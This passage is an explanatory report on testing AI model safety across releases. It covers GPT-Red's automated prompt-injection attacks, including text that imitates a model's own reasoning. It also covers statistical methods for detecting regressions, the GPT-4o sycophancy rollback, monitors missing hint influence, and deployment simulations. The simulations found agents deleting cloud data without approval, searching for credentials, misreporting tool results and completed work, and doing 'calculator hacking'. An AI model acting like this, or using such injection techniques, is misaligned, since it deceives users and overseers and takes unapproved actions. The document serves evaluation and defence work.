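GPT-Red instead uses many defenders. In each exercise, the attacker has a goal, such as getting an agent to leak simulated private data, and may edit one piece of untrusted material, such as a search result or a file. The attacker tries an attack on a defender, studies the result, revises the attack and then submits a version for scoring. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task.

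In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders encouraged attacks aimed at each one's particular weaknesses. When the researchers took attacks that had worked on one of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight, many failed, much as in the Gemma study.

OpenAI used as much computation to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. In a reproduction of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. An early version discovered a new class of attack in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained with GPT-Red's attacks, had a failure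 rate below 10%. OpenAI reports that the training did not affect normal capabilities, and it also ran targeted tests for over-refusal.

Human testers are still needed alongside GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that the model would miss. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and ordinary jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection, so a suite that relied on it would be weaker in those areas.

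For Astra, OpenAI combined its reruns of earlier jailbreaks with new red teaming by its latest internal attackers.

### Saturation and replacement

A test set is saturated when nearly all recent models pass it, so it no longer separates them. The Astra system card includes one health benchmark that is saturated and one that isn't. Five recent OpenAI models scored between 95.1 and 95.6 on HealthBench Consensus after adjustment for length, and between 51.8 and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI has found that gains on HealthBench Professional better predict gains on other held-out tests, and recommends it for measuring further progress.

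Safety tests saturate in the same way. OpenAI's earlier "Standard" evaluations had become relatively saturated, so it introduced Production Benchmarks, which contain conversations representative of difficult cases from real use. It also retired two prompt-injection sets, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. The replacements may also saturate soon. OpenAI introduced automated GPT-Red tests with GPT-5.6, and Astra has already reached 99.99% on the part that covers conflicts between instructions.

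Harder prompts don't necessarily make a test more useful. Anthropic gave higher-difficulty harmful requests to Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and their scores differed by at most 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. The new category on illegal substances was more informative because it covered a subject the old tests had missed.

Developers can also replace a benchmark gradually. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic kept a prompt-injection benchmark called ART, which recent Claude models had nearly saturated, and added a new one from Gray Swan that covers coding, computer use and other tools.

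A saturated set can still detect regressions, though it is less useful for comparing models. If every recent model passes 99.9% of the prompts, a candidate that passes only 97% has a problem worth investigating. A team can therefore keep a small sample of each retired set, with at least one prompt from every attack family, and run it on each candidate using little compute.

### Keeping the series comparable

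Changing a suite makes its scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Besides adding the category on illegal substances, Anthropic merged its tests on child grooming and sexualization and split disordered eating from suicide and self-harm. It also replaced the grader for long conversations about suicide and self-harm with two, one for each subject. But such changes can make scores more informative. In June, Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to 98.80% of risky requests about suicide and self-harm but 97.10% of those about disordered eating, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

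To keep the series comparable, a team reruns older models on the new set with the new grader. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Old prompts, old grader | Old prompts, new grader | New prompts, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 98% | 96% | 91% |
| Candidate | 98% | 97% | 94% |

The last column shows that the candidate is 3 points better than the previous model, although comparing the previous model's published 98% with the candidate's new 94% would suggest a 4-point regression. The middle column separates the effects of the two changes on the previous model's score, which fell 2 points because of the new grader and another 5 because of the new prompts. Producing the middle column takes little work if the team has saved the old responses, because only the grading has to be repeated.

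Anthropic's published figures show how much updating the tests can change a comparison between models. Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.53% on harmful requests in the April system card and 97.71% in the June one, after updates to the tests. Sonnet 5 scored 96.65% in June, which is 1.9 points below Sonnet 4.6's April score but 1.1 points below its score on the same version of the test.

A fixed correction would not solve this, because the same test update can affect models differently. Mythos Preview's score with thinking turned on fell from 97.35% to 95.86%, almost twice as much as Sonnet 4.6's. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview scored 94% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 76% in April. In June they scored 70% and 74%, with margins of error large enough that either model could be better. Anthropic had also changed how it combined results with and without thinking, so the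 test updates may not explain the whole change.

Teams sometimes can't rerun older models on a revised test. When Anthropic revised its tests on tracking and surveillance, it had already withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US export-control directive, so the June card gives no scores for those models on the revised tests. Running candidate tests on a model before it becomes unavailable would avoid this gap. Teams also need to record the exact version they tested, since OpenAI notes that its comparison scores may come from later versions of a model than the one it launched.

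### Tests built from an old model's failures

A test made up of prompts that an old model failed is biased against that model, even if the team reruns it for the comparison. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts. Each model always fails on the same prompts, and its failures are unrelated to the other's. If the team builds a test from the first model's failures, the first model will pass 0% of the test and the second will pass 90%. Building the test from the second model's failures would reverse the result.

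Randomness reduces this bias. If each failure were pure chance, the first model would score 90% on a rerun, the same as the second. Real failures are partly consistent and partly random, so an old model usually does better on a rerun than it did during collection, but still worse than it would on prompts that weren't selected because it failed them.

Many replacement sets have this bias because developers look for prompts that current models handle poorly. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not handle well, and its factuality test uses conversations in which people reported errors by earlier models. OpenAI warns that these scores do not represent error rates in normal use. Its fixed jailbreak set has the same bias against earlier GPT models.

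The bias matters mainly when the comparison includes the old model. A team can fairly compare two later candidates on the set if neither supplied its failures or trained on its prompts. To compare a new model with the old one more fairly, the team can give the same attacker equal time against each, pool the successful attacks and run the whole pool on both. It can also use prompts chosen without reference to either model's answers, like the plain requests in the Gemma study.

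OpenAI reports that in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If the attacks in those tests were designed to beat Sol or its predecessors, part of the 32.5-point gap comes from the choice of attacks. Searching equally hard for attacks against Astra would show how large that part is.

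## When is a worse score a real regression?

Suppose a team runs 1,000 harmful requests on two checkpoints. The old checkpoint fails on 10 and the new one fails on 20. A standard test that treats these results as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.07, which means two equally safe checkpoints would show a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, the team would not call this a regression.

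But the results aren't separate samples, because both checkpoints answered the same prompts. Suppose that matching them prompt by prompt gives this table:

| | New checkpoint passes | New checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint passes | 975 | 15 |
| Old checkpoint fails | 5 | 5 |

Only the 20 prompts on which the two checkpoints' results differ help show which checkpoint is worse. If the checkpoints were equally safe, each of those prompts would be as likely to be newly fixed as newly broken, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5. The probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to about 4%.

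The same totals can give very different p-values, and a team that saves only the totals can't tell which one applies. If 10 prompts had newly failed and none had been fixed, the p-value would be 0.002. If the new checkpoint had fixed all 10 old failures and failed on 20 other prompts, the p-value would be 0.10.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test item that the old version passes and the new version fails. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used the term for image classifiers and measured the negative flip rate, the share of all items that flip this way. In the example it is 1.5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate. Here that gives 75%, the share of the new checkpoint's failed prompts that the old one passed.

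A new model that is clearly better on average can also fail on problems the old one solved, which are called negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models whose average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old models solved 43 to 125 of the problems analysed, and each new model failed on 10 to 17 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the average gain was smaller, so a flat average doesn't mean that little has changed.

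Sheng and Lu also tested whether the KL divergence between two versions' token predictions could identify which items would flip. It often helped on programming and harder mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the best predictor.

### Repeated samples and similar prompts

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that an item can flip because of a model's normal variation, while an item that doesn't flip may have become much more likely to fail. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a 10% chance of drawing a harmful response from either checkpoint. With one response per prompt, about nine prompts will fail only on the new checkpoint and about nine only on the old one, even though the failure rate hasn't changed. McNemar's test allows for this because the two counts balance, but the list of nine new failures would be useless for debugging.

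To check which flips are real, the team can draw perhaps 20 new responses to each flipped prompt from each checkpoint. If the old checkpoint fails once and the new one fails eight times, the p-value for that prompt is 0.02. The original responses shouldn't count, because the team chose the prompt based on them.

Twenty responses to one prompt are weaker evidence than responses to 20 different prompts. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) collected 100 programs from each of 32 models for each of 119 tasks. The share of programs that worked but failed a security test was 2.7 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The p-value for this difference was 0.49 when they grouped the programs by task, but it would have been below 0.0001 if they had treated all 11,900 programs from each model as independent.

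Variants of the same attack need similar treatment. In the opening example, the 15 new failures might be five variants each of three attacks, and the five fixes might all be variants of a fourth. The comparison is then between three attacks that got worse and one that improved, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.63.

The paired bootstrap handles both problems. The team draws attack families at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It then recomputes both checkpoints' failure rates on that sample and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a common shortcut that resamples only the model's attempts at each problem. This shortcut leaves out some of the variation between problems, so the intervals can be too narrow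 on very small sets.

### Rare failures

A model that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If it passes n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the rate p at which the chance of passing all n tests, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%. Passing 1,000 tests therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3% at this confidence level. Ruling out rates above 0.003% takes about 100,000 tests, and a model with that failure rate would still fail about 300 times in 10 million similar requests.

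The value of n should count independent tests. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, introduced ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 simulated jobs in which an agent may be tempted to break a rule to reach a performance target. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, two for each job. Because the two runs of a job share most of their content, the researchers used n = 40 and got an upper limit of 8.8%. (They used a two-sided interval, which gives a limit nearer 3.7/n.)

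Comparing two rare rates takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, a team needs about 23,500 independent samples from each model. Harder prompts produce more failures and so need fewer samples, but the result no longer estimates the failure rate in ordinary use. A team can also forecast rare failures from a smaller sample, but this requires further assumptions.

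### Testing many categories

If a team tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Repeating the tests on 10 checkpoints would produce about 10 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 categories needs a p-value below 0.25%. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used this correction to compare eight models in pairs. The correction makes tests miss more real regressions. If an uncorrected test would detect a particular regression 80% of the time, the corrected test detects it only 41% of the time. Getting back to 80% takes 1.9 times as many prompts.

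The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories it flags. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. It then flags every category up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012 and the rest are above 0.05, the procedure flags all five, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

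During a run, a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed regression may reach users. A team can therefore test at the 5% level first, then retest only the flagged categories on the same number of new prompts. Requiring both tests to show a regression keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%, and the regression in the example is now detected 64% of the time.

### From "no significant difference" to a release rule

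OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking generally performs on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking on its difficult safety prompts, with statistically significant improvements in two categories. Two models may show no significant difference because they are equally safe or because the test was too small to detect one. Suppose a team uses 200 prompts, of which three newly fail and one is newly fixed. The p-value is 0.63, but the 95% interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 3. A rule that blocks a release only when the difference is significant would make small test sets the easiest to pass.

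A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team states in advance the largest loss it would accept, called the margin, and the candidate passes only if the data rule out a larger one. With b newly failing prompts and c newly fixed ones out of n, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the change in the failure rate is approximately

(b − c)/n + 1.645 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points, or five extra harmful responses per 1,000 requests like those in the test. The table applies the rule to four invented candidates, each tested on 5,000 independent prompts.

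| Candidate | Newly failing | Newly fixed | Change (points) | Upper limit (points) | McNemar p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.0 | Pass |
| B | 60 | 50 | +0.20 | 0.55 | 0.39 | Test more |
| C | 20 | 5 | +0.30 | 0.46 | 0.004 | Pass |
| D | 90 | 40 | +1.00 | 1.37 | Below 0.001 | Block |

Candidate B is not significantly worse than the old model, but it doesn't pass, because its true loss could exceed the margin the team said it would accept. Candidate C is significantly worse but passes, because its loss is almost certainly smaller than the margin. Candidate D fails because even the lower limit of its loss, 0.63 points, is above the margin. The team should decide the size of any extra test for B in advance, since adding prompts until a candidate passes would eventually let bad ones through.

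The margin determines how many prompts the team needs. If a candidate is equally good overall but its result changes on about 2% of prompts, the team needs about 5,000 prompts to give it an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.5 points. With a margin of 1 point, the team needs about 1,250.

Requiring a candidate to pass all 20 categories doesn't make it easier for a bad model to pass, so the team doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. The danger is rejecting good models. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each category and the categories are independent, it passes all 20 only about 1% of the time. The team can reserve the rule for its most important categories and use larger test sets for them.

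Small losses can add up. Ten successive releases that each score 0.4 points below their predecessor lose 4 points in total, so the team should also compare each candidate with a fixed older model.

For the most dangerous requests, fixing one failure doesn't make up for causing another, so a limit on negative flips may work better than a limit on the average. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that caps the negative flip rate at zero or another fixed maximum when updating a model. A release rule can use the same limit, but a limit of zero requires repeated sampling to confirm each flip, because even an unchanged model can fail by chance. If 1,000 prompts each have a 0.1% chance of failing, the unchanged model will fail at least once in 63% of test runs.

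### When the grader is wrong

When real failures are rare, most of the failures flagged by a fairly accurate grader can be false positives. Suppose 1% of a checkpoint's responses are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of these and 1% of the harmless responses. The measured failure rate is 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged responses are harmless.

A new version of the grader that flagged 2% of harmless responses would raise the measured rate to 2.9%, even though the model hadn't changed. A grader can also hide a regression. Suppose the next checkpoint gives harmful responses 1.5% of the time but surrounds them with warnings, so the original grader catches only 60% of them. The measured rate is still 1.9%. Redefining failure can also change the measured rate, as it did in the Gemma study.

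Grader errors and a real regression can both lower the same score, as appears to have happened in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Instant. On a set of known jailbreaks, GPT-5.1 Instant responded safely 97.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 Instant 87.8%. OpenAI attributed some of the measured failures to grader errors and the rest to an apparent regression on some requests in its "illicit" category. It doesn't say how many failures had each cause, so the size of the real regression is unclear. On difficult requests in that category without added jailbreaks, the rate of safe responses also fell, from 85.3% to 82.7%.

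In April 2026, OpenAI added another pair of cases to the card. A monitoring model read GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning to detect, for example, whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The monitor did worse than it had with GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests. In the first group, the reasoning often appeared to use the hint, but the grader detected no effect on the final answer and counted the monitor as wrong. OpenAI thinks this mismatch may explain a substantial part of the decline. In the second group, the reasoning rejected the hint, but the hint still made the model more likely to choose a wrong answer. These appeared to be genuine monitoring failures. OpenAI told the two cases apart by reading individual examples.

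Flawed prompts can also worsen a score. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking tried to answer 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But these prompts had strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, which didn't allow the models to say that the image was missing. With looser requirements, the rate was 54% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 34.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, so the strict format explained much of the increase but not all.

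A team that reads only the flagged responses can find harmless ones flagged by mistake, but not harmful ones the grader missed. It therefore also needs human labels for a random sample of passes from both checkpoints, and the labelers shouldn't know which checkpoint produced each response. Suppose the grader flags 100 of 5,000 responses. Labelers confirm that 60 of these are harmful and find two harmful responses among 400 randomly chosen passes. At that rate, the 4,900 passes contain about 25 harmful responses, so the estimated total is 85, or 1.7%. The estimate is rough because two in 400 is consistent with anywhere from 3 to 88 missed responses.

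A second grader, preferably from another developer, can check every response at lower cost. If only one grader finds a gap between the checkpoints, people can label the responses the graders disagree on. ODCV-Bench uses four models as judges and takes the median score. Each pair of judges agreed on whether a run was a violation 86.5% to 95.1% of the time. Three of the four were more lenient towards their own runs than the other judges were, by 2.5 to 5 points, so Li and colleagues excluded those scores. A developer that grades a candidate with a model from the same family could therefore miss a regression. Judges can also make the same mistake, and the researchers did not check the scores against human labels.

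### What comparisons of released models find

Comparisons of released models show some clear regressions, but fewer than the raw scores suggest. Li and colleagues ran two model versions from each of nine families on the same 40 jobs and compared the results with a paired bootstrap.

| Family | Change in violation rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
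| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen, smaller model | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen, larger model | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 to 3.1 Pro | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five, but only the rises for Grok and GPT have intervals that exclude zero. Judging by the width of the intervals, Grok's rise would clearly remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, while GPT's would be borderline. None of the falls is clear, although the average severity score fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini.

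The wide intervals don't show that the other models held steady. Only the new Claude, MiniMax and Gemini models would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. The intervals also don't include run-to-run variation, because each model ran each version of a job once, at a temperature of zero.

The study by Ford and colleagues shows how much the definition of harm can matter. Professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, and people rated the responses of two generations of models on a five-point scale. When every rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack, the success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Sonnet 4.5, but fell for the Pixtral and Qwen models.

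GPT's rise came mostly from "mildly harmful" ratings, which went from 4% to 14%, while "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Counting only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse, GPT's rate falls from 15.2% to 12.7%, while Claude's still rises from 5.7% to 8.2%. The panel also changed, from 17 raters to 12. A uniformly stricter panel can't explain the whole pattern, because two model families improved. Still, the comparison would have been much stronger if the second panel had also rated some of the first generation's responses.

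In the code study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the newest flagship in all seven families wrote working, secure code more often than the first. Results on individual weaknesses still got worse, and GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 types of weakness that the researchers examined most closely. Several types have only one or two tasks, so 100 samples per task are good evidence about those tasks but weak evidence about the type in general.

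Reading the code gave firmer evidence for one regression. On one task, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had replaced a plain text search with one that treats the user's input as a regular expression (a search pattern). An attacker can write a pattern that takes a very long time to run.

These studies compare releases, so they can't show which training step caused a change. A new release may differ from its predecessor in size, pretraining data and reasoning as well as in preference tuning. A developer can isolate the effect of preference tuning by testing the checkpoints from just before and just after it.

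## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

A candidate model can pass every test in a regression suite and still behave badly with users, because they ask for things the suite doesn't cover. This happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's review but the company had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the button data probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable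 answers.

Before release, the combined model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Results also looked good in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the model while the company tracked their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and chose to release the model.

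The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could also block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

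### What could have caught it

The most obvious omission was a direct test for sycophancy. OpenAI could have measured one form of it by asking the model each question twice, first neutrally and then with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The test would also have needed conversations about personal decisions and grievances, because much of the harm came from encouragement rather than factual errors. OpenAI would have had to run it on the model with all the changes combined, because each change alone may have had only a small effect.

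The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it measured users' approval, which the update had also partly trained the model to win. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a more flattering model does better in both training and the test.

Only the expert testers gave a warning, and it was vague. A team that gets such a warning can ask the testers for examples, turn these into prompts, and have other people compare the old and new models' responses without knowing which is which. This might take a few days, and it gives the team evidence to weigh against the other results.

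OpenAI published no KL figures for the update, so outsiders can't say whether KL would have given any warning.

Later sycophancy tests agreed better with real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an offline sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64%. In real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The results are close, but OpenAI could write the test only because it already knew to look for sycophancy.

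### Replaying real conversations

Deployment Simulation is an attempt to find problems without guessing them in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses it to forecast a candidate's behaviour:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeping the conversation up to each message.
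2. Discard the old reply and have the candidate write a new one.
3. Search the new replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each category, and measure how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the model's real replies and compare the rates.

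Freezing the graders keeps a change in the definition of misbehaviour from looking like a change in the model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series reasoning models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. They excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

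### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether Deployment Simulation could predict which behaviours would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are hard cases from real use like those in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. These prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, so there were 27 changes to predict across three releases. Thirteen of the real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right for 12 of these (92%), and the Challenging Prompts for seven (54%).

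Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% there, so the test was saturated and predicted no change. But the rate in real use went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

The evidence for the simulation's advantage is suggestive but weak. The simulation was right on five large changes that the prompts missed, and the reverse never happened, but the difference has a p-value of 0.06 under McNemar's test. When small changes are included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the prompts on 16.

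The method also forecasts rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. However, for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, and they scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of cases they later observed. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

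The table shows seven of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
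| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive because the rate tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new value. The worst failure is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast a sharp fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

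The overall result depends heavily on a few common behaviours because they have the most weight in the score. If the fabricated facts category had been left out, the average would have favoured the simulation. The simulation was also more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers can't use this pattern directly, because they don't know before release which rates will change.

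The team registered the forecasts in the table in April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. An earlier set, registered in March before the team improved the simulation, also failed to beat GPT-5.2's rates. The final version did beat rate estimates based on the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat that result as confirmation because it had corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

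The audit for new misbehaviour has succeeded once. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, when the researchers later simulated that release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. Finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

It is also unclear whether the method would have stopped the GPT-4o update. None of the 20 categories covers flattery in general, so the audit would have had to detect it as a new problem. The two closest categories are emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusional or paranoid beliefs. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a slight fall in both, but both rose.

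### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 both on conversations that users had with GPT-5.2 and on conversations that users had with GPT-5.4. Apart from sampling noise, any gap between the second replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the simulated environment. The gap between the two replays shows the effect of the changed mix of conversations.

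In an invented example, a behaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 10 times when the model replays its own conversations, and 15 times when it replays its predecessor's. The replay environment halves the rate, and using the older conversations then raises it by half. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of about 1.3.

In the real forecasts, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search or a file may no longer return what it did in the original conversation.

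The mix of conversations still matters. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

A team can cancel part of the environment error by replaying the same conversations with both the old model and the candidate. If the simulation halves every rate, true rates of 20 and 30 appear as 10 and 15, and the 50% increase is still visible. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used this comparison to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. A team can build a record of how accurate its forecasts are only if it keeps the method the same long enough to check them. OpenAI reports in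 the same card that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much in the meantime.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, since one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses.

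Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

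One such simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that when it monitored its employees' use of the model, it saw increases similar in size to those predicted. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 34 such actions, compared with 73 for Sol. However, Astra searched for credentials more often, and OpenAI warns that employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

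### A version outsiders can run

Outside researchers don't have access to private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether public ones could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by people in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in real use.

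The old public conversations from WildChat were still useful for forecasting. In Williams and colleagues' related analysis of three of the models, WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at roughly the rate seen after release, although the original replies could not have contained anything like it.

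Individual forecasts could still be far off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in the failure rate. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, and forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most.

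Forecasts from WildChat are least accurate for behaviour linked to agents, such as misreporting tool results or promising to keep working in the background. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and few resemble long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the others. This figure must use a different scale from the 3.6-fold average, because an average that low would be impossible if those categories were 37 times worse on the same scale. It therefore supports the conclusion that the agent forecasts were much worse, but not a precise estimate of how much. Even these results came from ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are less common than in OpenAI's coding product.

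### Models that recognize a test

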